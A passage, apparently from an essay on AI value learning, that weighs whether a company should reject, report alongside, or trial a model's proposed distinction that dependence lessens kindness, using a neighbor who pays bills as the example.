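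| Report beside the human concept | People cannot follow the distinction, or still disagree about whether it belongs to the same value | The neighbor who pays the bills keeps her 5.9, with a note that her help leaves him dependent |
| Reject | Raters accept decoys as readily and no other evidence supports the distinction, or its case rests on a false claim, or people won't accept what it implies | The company corrects the model's scores |

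A rejection applies only to the version of the distinction that the raters saw. They might reject a version that treats all dependence as bad and later accept an amended one.

With a belief of 0.56 and equal stakes, the company can justify a six-month trial of the amended distinction. If people read the results themselves, reporting dependence alongside kindness may still be the better choice. This gives them the information without deciding whether self-reliance is part of kindness, and it does little harm if the model is wrong. However, a note about dependence may lead readers to think less of the neighbor, so it isn't entirely neutral. If the company needs a single kindness score to train another model, a separate note won't help, and the company has to choose between the old concept and the trial.
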